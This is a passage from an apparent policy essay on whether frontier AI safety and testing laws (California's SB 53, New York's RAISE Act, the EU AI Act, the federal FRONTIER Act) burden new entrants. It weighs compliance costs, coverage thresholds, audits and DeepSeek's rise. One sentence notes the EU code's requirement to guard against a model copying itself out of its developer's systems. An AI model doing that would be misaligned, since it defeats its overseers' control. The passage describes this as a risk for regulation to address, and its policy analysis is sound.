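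Salvador is too quick to call the burden on entrants shallow. If established firms get approval sooner, delay also burdens entrants, and subsidies are a poor remedy for it. A government could easily pay the $235,000 test bill of the entrant in the example. Compensating it for a month's wait would take $10 million, and the entrant would still have lost a month to its rivals.

### Repairs, security and staff

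A testing law usually comes with other duties, and the most open-ended is fixing what the tests find. Under the EU code, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk must add protections and repeat the risk assessment. The repair might be a new filter on the model's answers or months of retraining. The Future Society allowed for a failed evaluation but not for the cost of the repair, which seems hard to estimate in advance. Defenders can fairly say that repairs are the purpose of the law, since a developer that releases a dangerous model leaves other people to suffer the harm. That justifies the expense but doesn't make it easier for an entrant to pay.

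Developers also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. As Kodama and Chen explain, developers who sign the EU code must at least defend the weights against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also guard against the model copying itself out of their systems. SB 53 is less demanding, requiring large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. Good security has a large fixed cost, though an entrant that rents its chips may get some of that security from the cloud provider.

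The legal exposure under SB 53 looks modest. Only developers with revenue above $500 million can be fined, including for breaking their own published safety plans. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. Smaller developers that train models above the size threshold still have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Europe, the deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. A small firm therefore needs someone on call who can recognise a reportable incident, even if incidents are rare.

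Finding specialist testers may be harder than paying them. The Future Society assumed that compliance would take five extra full-time employees for three months, and costed its specialist testers at about €425,000 a year, based on an Anthropic job advertisement. Five employees are a negligible share of a company of thousands but equal to a quarter of the workforce at a company of 20. According to Tech Trenches, the French developer Mistral had about 20 people when its co-founder Cédric O warned that the AI Act could kill it. Mistral survived, and O was lobbying against the rules at the time, so his warning is weak evidence of their cost.

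Qualified outside auditors are also scarce, according to Brundage and colleagues, who propose training academics to do some of the work. They also fear that auditors will turn down the riskiest models, because a lawsuit could cost far more than the audit fee. If a law made audits compulsory before there were more auditors, prices would probably rise, and developers with long-standing contracts would probably be served first.

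Finally, developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want new reviews after major changes as well as continuous automated monitoring. A law that required a full audit after every small update would be very expensive. The EU code avoids this by letting developers reuse earlier findings that still apply, and by not requiring outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Developers with several assessed models of their own to compare with can probably use this exemption most easily.

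### What does the law add?

A careful developer would pay many of these costs without any law, because it would test for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft and fix serious faults anyway. Only the extra spending that a law causes counts as a cost of that law. The Future Society counted costs this way, leaving out the safety work that developers already did.

The extra cost may be small for established developers. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had published policies that commit them to evaluating their models for severe risks. Lawmakers have also tended to follow what these companies do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones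 that mirrored industry practice became law.

An entrant may already spend less on safety than an incumbent, in which case the same law adds more to its costs. Suppose a law requires $2.5 million of safety work a year. An incumbent that already spends $2 million has to add $500,000, while an entrant that spends $300,000 has to add $2.2 million, more than four times as much. Counting only added costs, rather than the full $2.5 million, therefore makes the law look less expensive on average but can make it look more unequal.

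It is uncertain how often entrants start lower. The twelve companies with safety policies include Magic, a coding startup, so a small developer can adopt one, but they don't include Mistral or any Chinese developer. A company may also test without publishing a policy, or publish one and test poorly.

A low baseline can also have two explanations. The entrant may have a weaker model that needs less testing, in which case a badly designed law would make it pay for tests of little value. Or it may be saving money by skipping tests that its model needs, in which case the law removes a cost advantage gained by exposing other people to risk. The effect on the market is the same either way, but only the first case is a good argument against the law.

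Some of the gap is cheap to close. METR (2025) has put the text of a safety and security framework into the public domain, so a startup can adapt it instead of paying lawyers to write one from scratch. Developers can also share evaluation methods and testing infrastructure, as the EU code encourages. Neither measure helps much with security or repairs, which every developer has to handle on its own systems.

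### Can AI do the compliance work?

Defenders also reply that AI will soon do much of this work at little cost. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier made this argument in January 2026, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, though neither claims that compliance will become free. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over an increasing share of computer-based compliance tasks. One model can search another for weaknesses, run standard safety tests on it, help explain how it reaches its decisions, and handle much of the cybersecurity work. Agents can also track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, write the required reports, train employees, and correspond with regulators.

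They expect much smaller savings in three areas:

- Physical work, such as guarding a data centre.
- Tests that need people, including those in which human testers invent their own attacks on a model.
- Waiting periods fixed by law. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, no software can shorten the six months.

When O'Keefe and Frazier wrote, tests of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon still depended heavily on human experts. They thought such tests could be affordable for a large firm but too expensive for a small one. Supporters of a mandate consider these tests among the most important, so the costs that worry critics may be some of the last to fall.

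The evidence so far is thin. Some leading developers already use automated attacks to test their models, and compliance staff in other industries report that AI tools help them. O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about the claims of the many companies that sell such tools. None of this evidence measures how much an AI developer has saved. The AI agents that METR used in its inquiry at OpenAI were often unreliable. Agents have improved quickly, which supports the forecast, but a regulator also needs to know that an automated test would have caught a dangerous model.

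Lower prices may not reduce the total cost of testing, either. Auditors may spend the savings on more computing power, as Brundage and colleagues warned, and regulators could respond to cheaper tests by asking for more of them.

Timing matters most for an entrant. If a duty begins in 2027 and the tools that make compliance cheap arrive in 2029, a firm that runs out of money in 2028 gains nothing from them. O'Keefe and Frazier recognise this problem and suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They also want several companies to sell the tools, since a few dominant sellers could keep prices high. That may be hard to achieve because the incumbents have the best models, so an entrant could end up buying its compliance tools from a competitor.

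## Do the obligations reach only firms that are already large?

A developer that the law doesn't cover pays none of these costs, and supporters of recent bills say this protects entrants. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026, said it focused on only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill because it would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone", as quoted in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Lori Trahan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

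Lawmakers have based the thresholds for these obligations on the computing power used to train a model, the cost of training it, the developer's revenue, and the developer's spending on AI. These measures capture different firms and change at different speeds.

### How California's line moved

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol before training started, the ability to shut a model down, and, before release, risk assessments and safeguards subject to outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

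Both of SB 1047's tests measured the model rather than the company, so a startup that raised $150 million and spent most of it on one training run could have been covered before it had sold anything.

SB 53 started in 2025 with the same weakness, since its only threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute. That July, the committee added a second threshold, annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It also added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

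By September the bill had changed again. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to answer opponents raised the revenue test to $500 million, removed the audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed this version.

Raising the revenue test fivefold helped mid-sized developers. If incumbents had been using the bill to burden smaller rivals, this change worked against them. Dropping the audits is harder to interpret, because it helped the largest developers, the only firms that would still have had to pay for audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended, but their large members may simply have wanted a lighter law.

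### What a smaller developer still owes

SB 53 defines two categories of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. It also means that a startup might become "large" as soon as it sells control to a big company.

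A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to get in touch. Most developers publish this sort of information anyway, and the report can be part of a longer document they already write. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

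The large developer must do all this and also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects the model's weights, and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and normally send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months.

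Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires developers to perform specific tests. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises extensive testing there, it is legally bound to do it. An incumbent with a detailed framework has therefore taken on more obligations than a newly large developer that publishes a thin one. The newcomer's lighter obligations are a weakness if the aim is safety, but they are hardly a barrier to entry.

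### Other states

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that Rinehart analysed covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 uses California's two levels, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. The signed version applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

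New York's law is somewhat more demanding for a firm that has just become large. According to Gluck, large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the programme's running costs. If the shares were equal, a newly large firm would pay as much as Google. Shares based on revenue would avoid this. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file, but they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

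The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related state laws on frontier safety. The Massachusetts Senate has proposed bringing in independent evaluators, which would add an outside check similar to the one California removed. An audit requirement would burden a newly covered firm more than a duty to publish does, so the coverage threshold would matter more under the Massachusetts proposal.

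### Europe's lower line

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Act is therefore a testing mandate, unlike SB 53 and RAISE, which impose transparency duties.

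By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. That many models are hard to describe as the products of a handful of firms, and the number has presumably grown a great deal since. When American supporters say "only the giants are covered," they are describing American laws. The claim doesn't hold in Europe, where a developer with little revenue can bear the full set of duties.

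### The federal bills

The federal line has moved quickly too. A draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, defined large frontier developers by revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July. Its text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers, and the upper two count revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

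- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and report safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with the government, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
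- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. It must also retain a government-licensed verifier, with access to its records at any time, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The spending test, more than the revenue test, determines which developers fall in the middle tier. The revenue threshold is low, at $50 million over three years, which is less than $17 million a year and about a thirtieth of California's threshold. But a developer doesn't need an auditor unless it has also spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, or about $1 billion over three years. At the yearly rates that Denain and Wu reported, MiniMax would spend $423 million on research computing over three years and Z.ai $648 million. Salaries would bring both closer to the spending threshold.

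A spending test also limits what an audit can cost as a share of the budget of the firm that pays for it. For a developer that spends $333 million a year on AI, a level 1 audit in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues would cost 0.18% of that spending at the top price of $600,000, and a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.3%. For a firm that has just entered the top tier, continuous auditing at $5 million a year would cost 0.15% of its AI spending. All of these shares are below 1%, which seemed a reasonable cutoff for a negligible cost. Companies would have several models to audit in some years, but even five level 1 audits would stay under 1%.

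The FRONTIER Act could expose small developers in the bottom tier to large fines, whereas under SB 53 only large developers can be fined. Trahan's summary of the Act describes a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the transparency and reporting section, and some of that section's duties apply to every frontier developer. A small developer that published its report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. A court would probably not impose that much, but a startup's lawyers and investors would have to consider the risk.

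Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it still relies on independent verifiers, sets no binding federal safety standards, and leaves stronger state laws in place. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Without that restriction, a growing developer could face one threshold in federal law and another in each state, with a separate filing for each. This would raise the fixed cost of crossing the thresholds, though it wouldn't bring smaller firms under any one law.

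| Law or bill | Lightest duties start at | Heavier duties start at | Does it require testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Same | Yes, with outside audits |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 FLOP | Plus $500 million revenue in a year | No specific tests |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 FLOP | Plus $500 million revenue in a year | No specific tests |
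| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Same | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Plus $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years | Risk assessments and a yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very large |

### Who is covered today?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly count as large developers under the California and New York tests. All five exceed the revenue threshold. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was more than 20 times the annual threshold, and the company would probably also be in the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily exceed the revenue threshold too, so they qualify if they have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

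It is harder to say who is in the lightest tier, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. It may include well-funded startups with few sales and some Chinese developers. DeepSeek built its reputation on a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, so such a model would fall outside all the American laws and bills in the table. "A handful of large companies" therefore seems to be an accurate description of who bears the heavier American duties in 2026.

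### The White House deadline

In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is part of a voluntary pledge by six companies, not a federal mandate.

The SI (Super Intelligence) Force, the administration's AI task force, adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The deadline is part of a September accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it "nonbinding".

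The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. By 31 December, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

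So the deadline is a voluntary promise by the companies, and an entrant with no auditor on 1 January will not break any law. The deadline could still affect entrants indirectly, because six of the richest companies in the industry have agreed to hire from the same small pool of auditors in the same month. Successful state laws have also tended to copy what leading developers already do, so an audit that six incumbents chose for themselves could become the model for a legal duty on every developer above some threshold.

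### What happens when computing gets cheaper?

A threshold set in FLOP stays fixed while the price of a FLOP falls. A few years after the law passes, a startup may be able to afford a training run that only a very large firm could afford before. David Sacks made this objection in October 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The arithmetic supports him. O'Keefe and Frazier put the price of a 10^26 FLOP run at roughly $100 million in 2023, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. The table shows what each run would cost if the price halved every two years, and how a $600,000 audit would compare.

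| Year | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Audit as a share | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Audit as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 million | 6% | $100 million | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $2.5 million | 24% | $25 million | 2.4% |
| 2031 | $625,000 | 96% | $6.3 million | 9.6% |

The halving time is an assumption, but a slower fall would only delay the result. By 2031 in this example, the audit would cost about as much as training a model at the lower line. A law that used 10^25 FLOP as its only test and required outside audits would eventually cover many small firms and impose heavy costs on them. With the higher line, the same thing would happen a little under seven years later at the assumed rate.

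Sacks's objection has much less force against a law that adds a revenue test. Under SB 53 and RAISE, cheaper computing brings more firms into the lightest tier, where they must file a short report and give notice of serious incidents, but it can't move a developer with $50 million in sales into the heavier tier. The July FRONTIER Act's spending test protects small firms in the same way. These laws may eventually require model reports from many companies, which is a nuisance but not much of a barrier.

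Revenue and spending thresholds also reach smaller firms over time, but more slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money. More firms will also cross the thresholds because the AI industry is growing, but those firms really will have become large.

Revenue has a different defect: it is a poor measure of danger. A lab backed by billions from investors could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the light duties because it has chosen not to sell anything yet. California's $500 million test would miss it, and so would the July FRONTIER Act if the lab's revenue stayed below $50 million over three years. Every change that strengthens the coverage reply also leaves out some developers that lawmakers might want a safety law to include.

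As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a model trained with well below 10^26 FLOP may become as dangerous as models above that threshold were when the law passed. A legislator worried about bioweapons may therefore have reason to lower the threshold, while one worried about entrants has reason to raise it over time.

### Would firms stay below the line?

Size thresholds can keep firms small. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that French firms cluster just below that number. If AI developers behaved the same way, a threshold meant to protect entrants could discourage them from growing into serious competitors.

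A developer seems unlikely to stay small to avoid the obligations when the threshold is $500 million of revenue. If crossing it costs $2.8 million a year, the highest estimate for the paperwork under the original RAISE bill, a developer with a profit margin of 8% needs an extra $35 million in sales to cover the cost. A firm that doubles its revenue every year would gain that in about five weeks. Only a firm that had almost stopped growing would find it worthwhile to stay below the threshold, and incumbents have little reason to fear such a firm.

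California also gives a growing firm some warning. The heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million during 2027 takes them on in 2028. Under the July FRONTIER Act, qualification would be checked monthly, and a developer would have 90 days to comply from the date it qualifies, once the law's first year is over. That is a short time to write a framework, meet federal minimum requirements and find an auditor, so a developer would have to begin before it qualified.

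The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. Stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would probably make a model only slightly worse and would avoid every duty in SB 53. But an entrant that wants to match the leaders can't stop there for long, since the largest runs had already passed 10^26 by 2025. This kind of avoidance mostly harms the public, who get no safety report on a model almost as capable as the covered ones.

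Thresholds do much less about delay than about fixed costs. If a law made developers above $500 million wait for approval, a firm that had just crossed the line would wait as long as Google. The coverage reply works well for SB 53 and RAISE, which impose fixed costs. Under an approval regime such as the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, a threshold would only determine which firms have to wait.

### Startups that build on other models

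Most AI startups don't train models on this scale. They pay to use another company's model, or take one whose weights are public and train it a little further for a particular job (fine-tuning). If the duties also applied to everyone who altered a model, they would no longer reach only a handful of companies.

A startup that only sends requests to someone else's model doesn't train a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer under any of these laws. It might pay slightly more if the model's developer passed on its compliance costs. When those costs are a fraction of a percent of the developer's spending, the effect on prices should be too small to notice.

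Fine-tuning is trickier, because the American laws add the computing used for later changes to the computing used for the original training. Lawmakers had a good reason for this, since a developer could otherwise stop the first stage just short of the 10^26 FLOP threshold and do the rest under another name. But if a startup takes a public model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^24 of its own, the finished model is over the threshold even though the startup contributed less than 1% of the total computing.

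SB 53 does not seem to cover the startup. The committee's account of its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this startup has used only 10^24 FLOP. The July FRONTIER Act is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model with enough computing power, and its total includes modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". This most likely means that a developer can't split its own run in two, but a cautious lawyer might worry that the startup inherits the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. One more sentence in the bill would resolve this. If the startup did inherit that total, it would fall in the lightest tier, though it would still be subject to the daily fines described above.

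Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. The startup in the example would have to use more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times what it used. The rule is clear and protects almost all firms that fine-tune other people's models.

### Regulating the company

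Some of these difficulties arise when a law covers a company because of a model it develops. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed covering a developer because of its total spending on AI research and development instead. The duties would apply to how the company runs its business, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models.

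Proponents of a spending test give two main reasons for preferring it to a fixed threshold of training compute. Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now get large gains from letting models reason for longer and from techniques applied after the main training run. And many of the risks arise inside the company, before there is a finished model to measure. A spending test also spares a small firm that trains one large model cheaply, which a fixed compute threshold would wrongly cover as prices fall.

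The upper tiers of the July FRONTIER Act come close to this idea, though they apply only to developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 also combines a compute threshold with a second test, but it uses company revenue instead of spending. Spending seems better than revenue for protecting entrants because it tracks the budget a firm uses to pay for compliance. A spending test also covers well-funded labs with no sales, unless lawmakers add a revenue condition, as the FRONTIER Act does.

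Spending is harder to measure than revenue, which a company's accounts already report, because someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI development. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could cross the threshold by testing its models more. Few firms will ever be in that position, but there is no reason to count safety spending against them, and Congress could easily exclude it.

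A company-based rule can also miss a dangerous model from a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this to some extent, because they expect the most serious risks to appear first at the firms that spend the most. That expectation is less likely to hold if a new developer can reach the frontier without spending much.

### Who can move the line?

A threshold that suits 2026 may be wrong by 2029, so the power to change it matters as much as the number. The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave this power to California's attorney general, who could redefine "large developer" every year. The attorney general had to consider whether developers could tell before training that they would be covered, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could check the result. If developers with fewer resources turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the attorney general could propose a remedy to the legislature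 but could not extend the definition to them.

The enacted law sets stricter limits on changing its definitions. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. This protects small firms from a regulator who wants to expand the law, but it also keeps the 10^26 threshold in place until legislators find time to raise it. New York gives its regulators direct power to make rules, and the European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold as technology changes.

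The July FRONTIER Act does the most to protect entrants. The new under secretary for AI security could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, taking account of cheaper computing, better methods and inflation, and publish the reasons for each decision. If the price of computing halved every two years, doubling the compute threshold at each review would keep the cost of reaching it constant.

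The under secretary is not obliged to do so. The safeguard would also stop the regulator from bringing developers of models trained with 10^25 FLOP under the law if those models became capable of helping to build a biological weapon. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

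## Does DeepSeek show that newcomers can reach the frontier anyway?

Defenders of testing mandates also cite DeepSeek, which was less than two years old when it released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best, as evidence that the market will stay open whatever the law requires of the largest firms. DeepSeek's achievement was real, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. The example is also hard to reconcile with the defenders' claims that testing is cheap and that the laws apply only to large firms.

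### From hedge fund to frontier

Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that DeepSeek began in May 2023 as a spin-off of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. High-Flyer already used AI systems and computing hardware on a large scale for trading, and Ball thinks the skills this required carried over well to training models. So DeepSeek was new to the AI industry, but it had an established company behind it.

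DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word, which saves a lot of computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's performance as comparable to that of two leading American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 beat other open models, though it trailed both American models on factual questions in English.

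A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built it from V3. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It then trained the model on more worked examples, followed by a last round of reinforcement learning that made it more helpful and less harmful.

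DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the leading reasoning model, which OpenAI had shown four months earlier. Ball largely agreed. R1 matched o1 or came close on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek reached this level before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and much of its method, and charged one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1.

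### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The technical report says that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that it also excludes staff and hardware purchases, and that the much larger sums American executives mention probably include such costs.

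The technical report also gives the size of the cluster, 2,048 chips, which allows a rough guess at a fuller cost. Training V3 took about 57 days on the cluster. Renting the cluster for a year at the same rate would cost about $36 million, and V3's training would be 16% of that. That share is believable, since final training runs took 12% of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The $36 million still omits salaries and any other chips DeepSeek used.

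V3 was also a smaller advance than it seemed. According to Just Security, better algorithms usually halve training costs every eight months. At that rate, Wilson's $78 million figure for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, would fall to about $13 million by December 2024 from better algorithms alone. With cheaper hardware as well, Just Security estimates that a GPT-4-level run should have cost about $3 million by then. DeepSeek's $5.6 million falls between these figures. This helps the defenders, because other newcomers can follow a general trend more easily than they can repeat one company's breakthrough.

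### How close are the newcomers now?

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the larger model, V4-Pro, roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and put the gap at about eight months.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and kept some of them private. On one public mathematics test, V4-Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model for tests it knows about, so CAISI's estimate seems safer.

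Other estimates vary with the skill and the group of models:

- On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.
- On a combined index of many abilities, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and every model at the frontier was American.
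- The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, Epoch AI found with the same index.

DeepSeek is no longer the newcomer closest to the top. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence that month. It did much worse than leading American models at hacking, scoring 32.2% against their average of 76.2% in a joint British and American assessment, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

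Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, got closer still to the frontier. It scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, according to the firm's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) puts that two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and three below Claude Opus 5.5. The score also put Moonshot ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, released six days earlier, and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

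K3.1 Pro didn't hold that position. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because newer closed models had come out. Ahmed warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

Newcomers usually get within a few months of the frontier, so it is a slight exaggeration to say they reach it. But defenders of testing mandates don't need the stronger claim, because a follower can still hold down an incumbent's prices. K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and many customers will accept a model that is a few months behind at that price. Customers who need the strongest model for hard or unfamiliar work have less choice, because the gap is often widest there.

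### Does entry before a mandate predict entry after one?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply that August and before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its example therefore cannot show that a newcomer would have entered under those duties, which is what the critics dispute.

DeepSeek did face some testing rules at home. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this works much like an approval regime for chatbots. Technical guidance from early 2024 calls for developers to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable.

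Defenders of testing mandates could make more of the fact that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all grew up under a system that required them to test a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. This is some evidence that newcomers can succeed under compulsory testing, even when an official can refuse approval. However, the Chinese tests mainly cover forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights, and asking a model a thousand questions costs far less than studying whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. A list of successful firms also leaves out those that gave up, and a government that wants national champions may be lenient with promising applicants.

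The newcomers of 2026 are a fairer test because they arrived after the European and Californian duties began. But a Chinese developer with few assets in California has less to fear from the state's attorney general than a startup in San Francisco does. Critics could accept that Moonshot will thrive and still argue that the law will stop only its American equivalents. Mistral is a better case because it is based in France, can't avoid the AI Act and has signed the EU's code of practice. But it was already established when the duties began, so it can show whether a small developer survives a mandate, but not whether a new one would start under it.

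A proper test would compare the number of newcomers before and after a mandate, in places with and without one, and would include those that ran out of money or sold themselves to an incumbent. It would also check whether firms slowed down as they approached the threshold, and whether those that crossed it kept releasing models at the same pace.

Even this would take years because so few firms try. Suppose two newcomers a year normally get within six months of the frontier, and a mandate halves that number. Over three years, observers should expect three newcomers instead of six. But if the mandate had no effect and newcomers arrived at random, three or fewer would still appear about 15% of the time. Records of what each developer spent on compliance, and how long it waited, would probably be more informative than a count of entrants.

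### The critics' use of the same example

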